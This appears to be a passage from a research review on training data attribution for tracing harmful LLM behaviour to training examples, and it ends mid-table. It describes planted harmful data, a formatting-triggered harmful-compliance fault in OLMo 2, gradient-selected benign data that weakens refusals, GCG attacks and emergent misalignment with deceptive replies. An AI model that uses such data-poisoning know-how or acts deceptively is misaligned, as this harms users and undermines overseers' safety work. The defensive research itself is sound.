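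Other recent methods also rely on activations or learned representations. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) introduces AirRep, which trains an encoder specifically for attribution because ordinary embeddings are not optimised for it. *STRIDE* (Harrasse, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) estimates attribution in activation space. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual test examples as the query with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. The direction can come from a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) or a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into more interpretable features).

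Scoring examples along a direction could solve the problem with refusals. In the two-number example above, a probe trained to separate harmful answers from both refusals and ordinary answers might learn the weights (1, 3). The harmful answer (3, 1) then scores 6, the ordinary answer (0, 1) scores 3 and the refusal (3, −1) scores 0, so the refusal drops from second place to last. The probe can do this because it was trained with refusals as negative examples, whereas a single harmful query contains no information about what to rank low.

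Like classifiers, the newer methods need someone to label examples of the behaviour before the ranking begins. But a probe uses the activations of the model under study and can target a behaviour that no moderation service covers. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, filtering the OLMo 2 preference data with a probe reduced a harmful behaviour more than filtering with gradient-based methods or with a language model as judge.

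## Does removing the flagged examples stop the behaviour?

A removal test deletes the highest-ranked examples, retrains the model on the rest and measures whether the unwanted behaviour weakens. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) calls it a brittleness test. It needs no planted labels, and it resembles what a developer would actually do with a ranking. But retraining changes a model somewhat whichever examples are missing, so a convincing test compares four kinds of model:

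- one trained on all the data
- one retrained without the flagged examples
- several retrained without the same number of randomly chosen examples
- one trained on clean data alone, to show how far the behaviour could fall

The published tests on harmful data leave out the random removals, which makes their results much harder to interpret.

### Removing one example at a time

Leave-one-out retraining removes a single example $i$, retrains the model, and measures the change in the query's loss, $L(q, \theta_{-i}) - L(q, \theta)$. Variation between training runs can hide the small effect of removing one example, which may be why the methods Deng and colleagues tested on neural networks did no better than chance.

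Averaging over many training runs can reveal the effect of removing a single example. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a method for compressing gradients, describes such a test with GPT2-small, a model of 124 million parameters. The team chose 50 of 1,024 training passages at random and removed each in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, comparing models that had the same starting weights and batches, for a total of 2,550 training runs. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra. The scores therefore predict the effects of removing single examples only roughly, and the training set was tiny.

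### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests groups instead. Researchers draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, often half of it each time, and train a model on each. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of its examples' attribution scores. The actual output, $f_q(S_j)$, is a measurement on the retrained model, such as its loss on the query. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the two, which compares their rankings:

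$$\mathrm{LDS}(q) = \mathrm{Spearman}\left(\Big\{\sum_{z \in S_j} \tau(z, q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}, \; \big\{f_q(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\right)$$

Suppose four training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the output is the probability of an unsafe answer.

| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual probability | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
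| A, C | 5 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| B, D | 3 | 0.7 | 3 | 2 |
| C, D | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

Two of the ranks are off by one, so the correlation is $1 - 6 \times 2 / (4 \times 15)$, or 0.8. The final score is the average over all queries.

Training noise lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If $\rho$ is the correlation without noise, $R$ the number of training runs averaged for each subset, and $\lambda$ the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, the measured correlation is

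$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

The estimated median $\lambda$ is 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With one run per subset, a perfect method would score only about 0.48 on the image classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. With five runs, it would score about 0.77 and 0.96. Two papers that average different numbers of runs can therefore report different scores for the same method.

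Vary and colleagues also show how to estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. The correction reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. But the LDS still takes a lot of compute. One fine-tuning run of the 8B model in DATE-LM takes about 24 GPU-hours, so 100 subsets with five runs each would take about 12,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 24 for a single removal test.

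Scores in recent work vary a lot. *MAGIC* (2025) reports that its attribution method, also called MAGIC, reaches an LDS near 1.0 when about 1% of the data is left out, compared with less than 0.4 for earlier methods. MAGIC's accuracy falls when 20% is left out, because the effects of examples no longer simply add up. On GPT2-small, with half the data left out each time, *LoRIF* reports 0.34 for its most accurate standard version.

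### Redundant examples

Adding up scores also fails when examples can replace one another. Suppose A and B are each enough to make a model give an unsafe answer, and C and D have no effect. Removing both A and B would stop the behaviour, but leave-one-out retraining would give each an effect of zero because the other remains. The LDS does better, since A and B can both have high scores, but adding any four scores cannot capture the fact that having both has the same effect as having one. Over the six possible pairs, the best achievable LDS is about 0.77. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about real retraining experiments, where summing individual scores can lose information about joint effects.

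Redundancy also makes removal tests insensitive. Suppose each planted example independently has a 5% chance of being enough to break a model's refusals, so that $n$ examples give an attack success rate of $1 - 0.95^n$. With 250 planted examples, the rate is nearly 100%. Removing half of them leaves it at 99.8%, removing 90% leaves it at 72%, and removing 98% leaves it at 23%. In the RepT test on Llama-2-7B, LESS placed 60 of 250 planted examples in its top 250. Removing that list would probably have no measurable effect on the attack success rate, even though it contains far more planted examples than a random list would.

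The LDS would not help much here either. A random half of the data would contain 125 of the 250 planted examples, give or take 8, so every retrained model would be almost equally unsafe. Because the differences between the models would be mostly training noise, every attribution method would score badly.

Rankings may also concentrate on redundant examples. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that the most influential examples often form clusters, so a short list may cover only one of several sources of a behaviour. Removing the listed examples could even expose another source. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), researchers removed the email addresses that a model had revealed and retrained it, after which it revealed others. Five fresh models trained on the full data revealed fewer new addresses,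 so training noise was not the cause. However, removing random addresses also led to more new ones than in the fresh models, so the effect did not come only from removing memorised addresses.

### Where detection and removal disagree on facts

The clearest disagreement comes from FTRACE, a dataset for tracing true facts to the training examples that support them. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and measured how often it still gave the correct answer. A lower rate means the removed examples mattered more.

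| Method | Pythia-1B, recall at 50 | Pythia-1B, correct after removal | Llama-3.2-1B, recall at 50 | Llama-3.2-1B, correct after removal | Llama-3.1-8B, recall at 50 | Llama-3.1-8B, correct after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.493 | 0.858 | 0.357 | 0.866 | 0.393 |
| Rep-Sim | 0.120 | 0.573 | 0.450 | 0.357 | 0.370 | 0.400 |
| LESS | 0.174 | 0.367 | 0.165 | 0.304 | 0.036 | 0.293 |

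BM25 finds far more of the supporting text than LESS does, but removing the examples LESS selects harms all three models more. Jiao and colleagues conclude that LESS finds examples that influence the model even when they do not state the fact. This is plausible because a model may already know a fact from pre-training, and then it does not answer correctly because of the supporting text in the fine-tuning data.

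The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The rates for Pythia-1B are all multiples of 1/150, which fits five answers to each of 30 questions. The gap between 0.493 and 0.367 would then equal about four questions. If the five answers to a question usually agree, the standard error of the gap could be 13 percentage points, as large as the gap. The questions were also selected because the original model answered them correctly in all five runs. Any retrained model would probably do worse on them, and measuring how much worse would require retraining after removing random examples. The methods may also have deleted different amounts of data in total, since one method's lists for different questions may overlap more than another's.

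On DATE-LM's false-fact set, methods with higher recall usually reduce false answers more when the examples they rank highest are removed. The rank correlation between recall at 50 and the reduction in false answers is 0.72 for Pythia-1B, 0.58 for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, which was tested with five methods. But on Llama-3.1-8B, Grad Sim and Rep-Sim had almost the same recall and very different results after removal. When the top ten examples per entity were removed, the model gave the false answer 1% of the time with Grad Sim's list and 20% with Rep-Sim's. On Llama-3.2-1B, Rep-Sim had the third-highest recall of seven methods but the worst result after removal.

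A less compute-intensive test on OLMo-3-7B also suggests that Rep-Sim finds relevant text that has little effect on the model. The test uses the tail-patch score, which measures how much one extra training step on the top-ranked examples raises the probability of the query's answer. *LoRIF* reports that a language model judged Rep-Sim's top results more relevant to the query than LoGra's (2.83 versus 2.49 out of 5), but Rep-Sim's tail-patch score was only 0.144, compared with LoGra's 0.546. The tail-patch score favours gradient methods such as LoGra, though, because a training step follows the gradient and these methods use gradients to rank examples.

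### Removing 30 examples in DATE-LM

For harmful answers, Jiao and colleagues removed the top 30 examples from the sets without distractors. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model and planted set | All data | Clean data | Rep-Sim | GradSafe | WildGuard | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, ToxicChat | 9.3 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Pythia-1B, XSTest-Response | 74.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 |
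| Pythia-1B, JailbreakBench | 38.7 | 33.3 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ToxicChat | 17.3 | 11.3 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, XSTest-Response | 68.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, JailbreakBench | 52.7 | 47.3 | 54.0 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToxicChat | 40.7 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest-Response | 86.0 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
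| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 58.7 | 55.3 |
| Mean | 49.6 | 40.1 | 47.1 | 46.7 | 48.9 | 40.7 |

LESS has the lowest rate of the four filters in every row. Its mean of 40.7% is almost as low as the clean models' mean, although at least 36 planted examples remained each time. WildGuard detects planted examples better on average, but removing the examples it flagged hardly changed the mean rate. Noise is unlikely to put the same method first nine times, so LESS's lead is probably at least partly real.

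Part of LESS's lead may come from the choice of test prompts. The numbers of test prompts appear to match the numbers of queries, so LESS may have used the test prompts to choose which examples to remove, whereas WildGuard doesn't use them. For the false-fact task, the test questions are explicitly the queries. But this can't explain the whole lead, because Rep-Sim uses the same queries and LESS beat it in all nine rows.

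The individual rows are much less reliable. On Llama-3.1-8B with JailbreakBench, Rep-Sim had an AUPRC of 0.980, so nearly all of its top 30 examples must have been planted. Yet the attack success rate rose from 60% to 74% after these examples were removed (from about 90 to 111 unsafe replies out of 150). There is no obvious reason why training on fewer harmful answers would make a model more harmful. The standard error of the difference is 5 to 12 points, depending on how often the five replies to a prompt agree, and this does not include variation between training runs.

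Other rows are odd in the same way. LESS ranked all the planted JailbreakBench examples first for Pythia-1B, but removing 30 of them raised the rate from 38.7% to 42.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B with ToxicChat, all four filtered models were safer than the clean one, LESS's by 9.3 points, although each was still trained on at least 67 of the 97 planted examples. Removing some of the harmful data should not work better than removing all of it, unless the filters also removed ordinary examples that weaken safety. A simpler explanation is that rates vary by several points between training runs, and averaging over five inference runs does not reduce that variation.

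The test also leaves little room for improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench, the clean and unfiltered models differ by only four points. Detecting a difference that small reliably (with 80% power at the 5% significance threshold) would take about 2,400 independent replies from each model.

### Removing 100 examples in DABUF

Pan and colleagues removed the top 100 examples. The rates are again attack success rates in per cent, measured on 30 test prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response.

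| Training data | Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | Llama-3-8B, XSTest-Response | Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | Gemma-2-9B, XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 93.3 | 50 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Clean data | 66.7 | 0 | 83.3 | 70 |
| Without OpenAI moderation's top 100 | 96.7 | 25 | 90.0 | 45 |
| Without GradSafe's top 100 | 93.3 | 25 | 86.7 | 60 |
| Without WildGuard's top 100 | 90.0 | 15 | 80.0 | 20 |
| Without Llama Guard's top 100 | 90.0 | 50 | 90.0 | 30 |
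| Without DABUF's top 100 | 86.7 | 5 | 66.7 | 15 |

DABUF has the lowest rate of unsafe replies in all four columns, but the sizes of the improvements differ greatly. On ToxicChat with Llama-3-8B, the rate falls from 93.3% to 86.7%, which is a drop from 28 unsafe replies to 26. If only two prompts changed, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, both would change in the same direction half the time. On XSTest-Response, unsafe replies fall from 10 to 1 and from 20 to 3, which is too much to be explained by the small number of prompts.

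The clean models are a poor baseline for judging the filters. Pan's team trained them only on ordinary dialogues, whereas the filtered data could still contain harmful requests with safe answers, which teach a model to refuse. This probably explains why filtered Gemma-2-9B scored 15% on XSTest-Response, where lower is better, while the clean model scored 70%. All five filters led to better scores than the clean model's on this test, including OpenAI's moderation service, which had removed only 19 of the 66 planted examples. A fairer comparison would be a model trained on the ordinary dialogues and the safe answers, without the unsafe ones.

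Two filters with the same detection scores led to very different results after removal. On XSTest-Response with Llama-3-8B, Llama Guard and DABUF each ranked 57 of the 66 planted examples in their top 100, so they had at least 48 in common. After each filter's top 100 were removed, the attack success rate was 50% for Llama Guard and 5% for DABUF. The few planted examples that differed may have been especially influential, or the 43 other deletions may have mattered. The gap may also come from random variation between the two training runs. Retraining each model with several seeds would show whether that variation is large enough to explain it.

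The biography test raises the same doubt. Before filtering, Llama-3-8B's recognition rates for male and female physicians differed by 0.16. Removing DABUF's top 100 examples lowered this gap to 0.14, while removing Ada3's top 100 raised it to 0.28, even though 50 of them were biographies planted with the wrong label. Pan and colleagues suggest that Ada3 also removed useful examples. If these included correctly labelled female physicians, losing them could well have increased the bias. But DABUF's list contained 61 planted biographies, not many more than Ada3's 50, and without repeated training runs it is unclear how much of the difference between 0.28 and 0.14 is noise.

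### Better controls

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled removal test in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They trained small language models on Wikipedia and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used influence functions to find the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon itself, about 2.5% of the training data. They then retrained without these sentences, without 60,000 random ones of the same length and similar word frequency, or without the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. They repeated this with five initialisations, keeping the starting weights and data order the same within each comparison. The test sentences were different from the queries.

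Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon and every initialisation. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the ones BM25 chose, so shared vocabulary does not explain the effect. Removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so influence functions are not just finding generally useful text. In the five cases where Dai and colleagues could make the comparison, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number that contained the phenomenon, even though a planted-label test would have counted all the influential ones as mistakes.

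*LoRIF* describes another useful control, removing the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. Deleting data usually shortens training, which alone can make a model worse. On GPT2-small, removing the top 10% of examples for a query raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts the query text) by 7.9, while removing the bottom 10% lowered it by 2.7. Both removals shortened training equally, so the difference must come from which examples were removed. The test covered only ten queries, but it used three seeds for each removal.

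Similar controls would be practical for DATE-LM's smaller models. Fine-tuning one of them takes about 4 GPU-hours, so five random removals for one test set would take about 20 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for the 8B model.

Scoring an existing ranking against planted labels takes almost no computation and no further training run, so researchers can compare dozens of methods and cutoffs on the same data. Removal tests are slower and noisier, but they measure what a developer usually wants to know, and they credit a method for finding harmless-looking examples that cause harm. It seems sensible to use planted labels to narrow down the methods and then run controlled removal tests on the best few. Those tests should use data where planting changed the behaviour a great deal, and remove enough examples to overcome redundancy. Researchers can also run removal tests on data where nobody knows which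 examples are responsible, such as the preference data for OLMo 2.

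## How can attribution be tested when nobody planted the harm?

A developer whose model misbehaves after ordinary training has no list of planted examples, so they cannot compute precision at k directly. They can instead ask a language model which examples look harmful, have people read the top-ranked examples, or retrain without them and see what changes, though these methods can disagree.

### A fault in OLMo 2's preference data

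*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, studies such a case in OLMo 2. The model's developers first fine-tuned it on example answers and then used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO training example is a prompt with two responses, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. To build the 378,341 pairs, the developers sampled responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They accepted the highest-graded response to each prompt and chose the rejected one at random from the rest. In some pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused it.

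After DPO, the 7B model complied with some harmful requests when the prompt also contained a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 replies to each of 120 such prompts, and GPT-5-mini judged 7.63% of the replies harmful. The rate was close to zero before DPO, and stayed low after DPO when the prompt had no formatting instruction. The 32B model had the same fault, with a rate of 25%.

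Xiao and Aranguri found this behaviour without looking for it. They measured how the model's replies to random user prompts had changed during DPO, and grouped these changes with the training pairs that pointed in the same direction. In one group, the model had learned to use bold text, and in another, to give longer replies to greetings. A third group contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterwards.

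### Ranking pairs by activation differences

Their ranking makes use of the two responses in each pair. Let $\bar a(p, r)$ be the average activation over the tokens of response $r$ to prompt $p$, at layer 20 of the model before DPO. A training pair with accepted response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$ then has the vector

$$v = \bar a(p, r^+) - \bar a(p, r^-)$$

The query is the same kind of difference, between a harmful reply from the model after DPO and a safe reply from the model before it, averaged over 150 prompts that trigger the behaviour. A pair's score is the cosine between its vector and the query. Xiao and Aranguri call the query a "probing vector", but it is an average, not a trained classifier. As a check, they added it to the activations of the model before DPO. Harmful replies to prompts with a formatting instruction rose from 0% to 29%, and replies to the other harmful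 prompts hardly changed.

The subtraction also solves the problem that refusals cause for plain similarity. In the earlier two-number example, a harmful answer was (3, 1) and a refusal was (3, −1). A pair that prefers the harmful answer has the vector (0, 2), and a pair that prefers the refusal has (0, −2). The dangerous request cancels out, and the two pairs land at opposite ends of the ranking.

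### What changed after retraining

Xiao and Aranguri removed the 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. In other runs, they kept these pairs but switched the labels, so the model learned to prefer the originally rejected response. They compared their ranking with random selection, a version of LESS for preference pairs, and a language-model judge that rated how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies after retraining. With the original data, it was 7.63%.

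| Ranking | Removed: 3,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | Switched: 3,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activation differences | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

With 30,000 pairs, activation differences gave the lowest rates, 2.86% after removal (a 63% reduction) and 1.66% after switching (a 78% reduction). Other methods did better on shorter removal lists. For example, removing 3,000 pairs chosen by the judge lowered the rate to 3.48%.

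Removing random pairs should hardly affect the behaviour, so the random results show roughly how much the rate varies between training runs. With the original model included, the four rates are 7.63%, 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%. Their standard deviation is about 0.7 points, so two runs could easily differ by a point or more by chance. The three methods' best results (2.86%, 3.10% and 3.48%) are therefore too close to tell which method is best. But all three are far below the random results, which is good evidence that the rankings found pairs that contribute to the behaviour.

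The published 95% intervals, at about ±0.2 to ±0.5 points, do not include variation between runs. They may also understate the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts. The paper describes them as bootstrap intervals over prompts, but the interval for the random removal of 12,000 pairs, ±0.49 points, is what 12,000 independent replies would give:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0818 \times 0.9182}{12{,}000}} \approx 0.0049$$

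The reported interval for the original model is ±0.36 points. Resampling prompts would give an interval that narrow only if all 120 prompts had about the same rate of harmful replies. If half of them had a rate of 15% and the rest had a rate of zero, the interval would be about ±1.4 points.

With LESS, the rate of the behaviour unexpectedly rose from 3.10% to 5.78% when the list of deleted pairs grew from 12,000 to 30,000, although the longer list contains the shorter one. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy further down the ranking, but noise would only add irrelevant pairs, and deleting those should not bring the behaviour back. Either the extra 18,000 pairs had been suppressing the behaviour, or the rate was higher by chance in that retrained model.

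Switching needs a different baseline from removal. Switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 4.96%, achieving nearly half the improvement that activation differences did. Reversed labels partly cancel the rest of the preference training, so they probably weaken whatever DPO taught, good or bad. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fits this explanation. It rose from 53.8% to 72.5% with DPO, but reached only 68% to 70% in every run with 30,000 switched pairs, including the random one. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by activation differences left it at 72.9%.

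The results also depend on how accurately GPT-5-mini labels replies as harmful or safe. A person labelled 250 replies that it had called harmful and 250 that it had called safe, and agreed with 90.6% of its labels. The effect of the 47 disagreements depends on which group they came from. If all of them were safe replies that GPT-5-mini had called harmful, the true rates of harmful replies would be about 6.2% before removal and 2.3% after it, a drop of 63%. If they were split evenly between the groups, about 9.4% of the "safe" replies would really be harmful, and the true rates would be about 16% and 12%, a drop of 25%. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since most of the safe replies are presumably plain refusals, but separate agreement figures for the two groups would show whether it is.

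Xiao and Aranguri also knew which language model had written each response, so they tried removing every pair with a response from the four models most over-represented at the top of a ranking. The lowest rate, 1.17%, came from a variant that scores each pair by its closest match among the 150 individual query vectors. Removing the judge's four models gave 3.03%. However, the variant's four models had written the accepted response in about a quarter of all pairs, compared with 8% for the judge's four. No run removed four randomly chosen models, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from deleting more data.

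### Is planted harm too easy to find?

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* also gives a reason to prefer cases like this one to planted harm. It cites Minder and colleagues (2025), who argue that fine-tuning on narrow data leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which make the behaviour unrealistically easy to detect. A method that compares activations might therefore succeed on a planted test set but fail on a production model. The concern seems most serious when every planted example shares one trigger or one false fact, and less serious when a few varied examples are mixed into a large general dataset.

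The OLMo 2 results do not test this argument. A test would require producing the same behaviour twice, once with a narrow planted set and once through broad training, and applying the same attribution methods to both. The study also retrained only the 7B model and traced only one behaviour, because few developers release their training data and intermediate checkpoints. Xiao and Aranguri found another fault, in OLMo 3 7B, where DPO raised the rate of harmful replies to certain role-play prompts from 39.3% to 70.0%, but they did not report retraining that model to confirm the source.

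The OLMo 2 fault was also easy to trace in one respect, because a toxicity judge could find many of the responsible pairs. In those pairs, the accepted response visibly complies with a bad request.

### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, describe an experiment by He, Xia and Henderson (2024) where such a judge would have failed. He, Xia and Henderson searched harmless instruction data for examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of refusals:

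$$\mathrm{score}(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $g(z)$ is the gradient of a training example, and the other two are average gradients for harmful and safe answers to the same requests. Fine-tuning on the 100 selected examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. None of the selected examples contained anything harmful. Lists, bullet points and maths questions were unusually common among them. A moderation classifier that worked perfectly would label all 100 safe and give the ranking a precision of zero. (Fine-tuning on 100 examples alone does not show how much they matter within a large dataset, however.)

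Reddy and colleagues tested a similar idea on all 939,343 fine-tuning examples in the Tulu 3 dataset. They ranked the examples by how similar their gradients were to those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another collection, removed the top 20%, and trained three small models on the rest, with three seeds each. Then they attacked the models with GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request to make the model comply. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

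| Model | All data | Judge's worst 20% removed | Gradient method's top 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The gradient method also did better than both random removal and He, Xia and Henderson's score. These comparisons rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that training on less data made the models safer.

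The judge may have been a weak baseline, though. It rated each example's safety from 0 to 5, which is too coarse to rank nearly a million mostly harmless texts. It removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three maths collections, while the gradient method removed 7.9%, 19.4% and 17.2%. The judge's nearly identical rates suggest that most maths problems had the same score and that the filter chose among them more or less at random. If so, much of its list was close to random, and a judge with a finer scale might do better.

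It is also unclear which of the removed examples caused the damage. In one maths collection, the removed examples more often contained error messages from failed Python code. Reddy and colleagues call such patterns "only suggestive" and propose removing just the examples with error messages to see whether the attack success rate falls.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025), who first reported it, fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, while models fine-tuned on secure code did not. If the query is malicious advice about marriage, the correct attribution is therefore an example of insecure code, which a reader looking for similar content would mark as an error.

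Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients show this connection. They scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by each example's average gradient similarity to misaligned replies from the fine-tuned model. The ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. Chance is 0.5.

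Even an AUC of 0.865 is modest for a search through a large dataset. Suppose only 1% of the data is insecure, and the scores of secure and insecure examples follow bell curves of equal width. Then about 20% of the examples in the top 1% of the ranking would be insecure at an AUC of 0.865, and about 2.5% at 0.604.

Kowal and colleagues compared several methods on four datasets in which half the examples were normal and half were misaligned. The misaligned halves contained bad medical advice, extreme opinions, insecure code or maths answers with mistakes. As queries for Concept Influence, they used persona vectors from earlier work by Chen and colleagues (2025). Each is an activation direction $v$ for a trait such as "evil". Concept Influence estimates how training on an example changes the activation along $v$:

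$$\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(q)\big)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

Two other methods use no gradients and need less compute. The vector filter scores an example by $v \cdot a(x, y)$, the activation along $v$ when the model processes prompt $x$ with the recorded answer $y$. The projection difference subtracts the same score for the model's own answer $y'$, giving $v \cdot [a(x, y) - a(x, y')]$, so an example scores near zero if its recorded answer repeats what the model would have generated.

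Kowal and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B without the top-ranked examples and found that, on all four datasets, Concept Influence reduced the "evil" trait more than ordinary influence functions did. The vector filter worked well on medical advice and opinions but sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, plausibly because a wrong sum does not read as evil even if training on it affects the model's behaviour. The projection difference was also less reliable on the maths mistakes, but it was the best method for sycophancy on two of the datasets, so the order of the methods depends on the trait.

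The vector filter was also the best method on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. A model trained on the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest had an evil score of 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for a model trained on all of it, and followed instructions equally well. Both scores are very low, and the evil score generally rose with the amount of data, so the smaller dataset may account for some of the difference.

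Paulo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a content label is not enough. All 5,900 examples in one of their training sets give bad career advice, so they would all get the same simple harm label. OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned replies about 45% of the time after fine-tuning on the full set. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the lowest 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% hardly changed it. The team trained 12 models for each condition, with four sets of starting weights and three data orders, so variation between runs is a much smaller concern than in the OLMo 2 study.

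They then mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard, the moderation classifier, separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. All examples in WildGuard's top 20% were bad advice, as were 96% of those in EK-FAC's. Yet retraining without the examples on EK-FAC's list reduced misalignment slightly more than retraining without those on WildGuard's.

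It is still unclear why some bad advice is more influential. One of the most influential examples advises a paralegal who wants to move into tech to learn COBOL or get "a certification in typewriting". One of the least influential recommends a beginners' Excel course to an experienced business analyst. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm and other qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence scores.

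### Judges and human reviewers

Judge labels are still useful if the aim is to remove harmful text whatever its effect, but they need a correction for the judge's errors. Suppose a judge recognises a share $s$ of harmful examples and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If it flags a share $o$ of the top $k$, the estimated precision is

$$\mathrm{P@}k \approx \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a list where the judge flags 30% has an estimated precision of about 29%, so the correction hardly matters. If the judge flags 6%, the estimate is only about 1%, and a small error in $f$ would change it greatly. The judge can therefore grade the top of a good ranking fairly well, but is much less useful for estimating how many harmful examples remain further down, which recall requires.

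People can check a sample of the judge's labels or read the top-ranked examples themselves. Kowal and colleagues warn that reviewers differ from one another, miss patterns and tend to find what they expect. Mixing the top-ranked examples with random ones, without telling reviewers which are which, would reduce that last bias. It would not help them recognise examples that look harmless but cause harm, or that look relevant but don't.

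In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found examples that look relevant but did not cause the behaviour. They identified features in four models' activations that produce misaligned behaviour when amplified, then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most. The results included stories about villains, domination and manipulation, which a reviewer could easily accept as the source of an "evil" persona. They then fine-tuned three of the models on 500 or 1,000 of these texts, lightly cleaned and paired with suitable prompts. At most 4.58% of the replies were misaligned, and in that run 32% were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new prompts and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, produced misalignment rates of up to 10.42%, with fewer than 10% of replies incoherent. Similar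 pairs based on random documents gave 3.96% with the same model and learning rate, so the documents' content did matter.

Retraining isn't decisive here either, because the models had already learned these features in pre-training, and adding a thousand documents afterwards is very different from leaving them out at the start. Web text also doesn't read much like a chatbot's answers, which could explain the incoherent replies. A direct test would filter such documents out before pre-training or add them during it, but Vetter and colleagues didn't have enough compute for that.

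## Why are scores from models of different sizes hard to compare?

Companies deploy models far larger than most of those used to test attribution, so it would help to know whether attribution gets easier or harder as models grow. Two published tables appear to show which. In the first, Li and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-70B on harmful answers, using LoRA for both.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, P@100 | Llama-2-70B, P@100 |
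|---|---|---|
| RepT | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| LESS | 0.851 | 0.380 |
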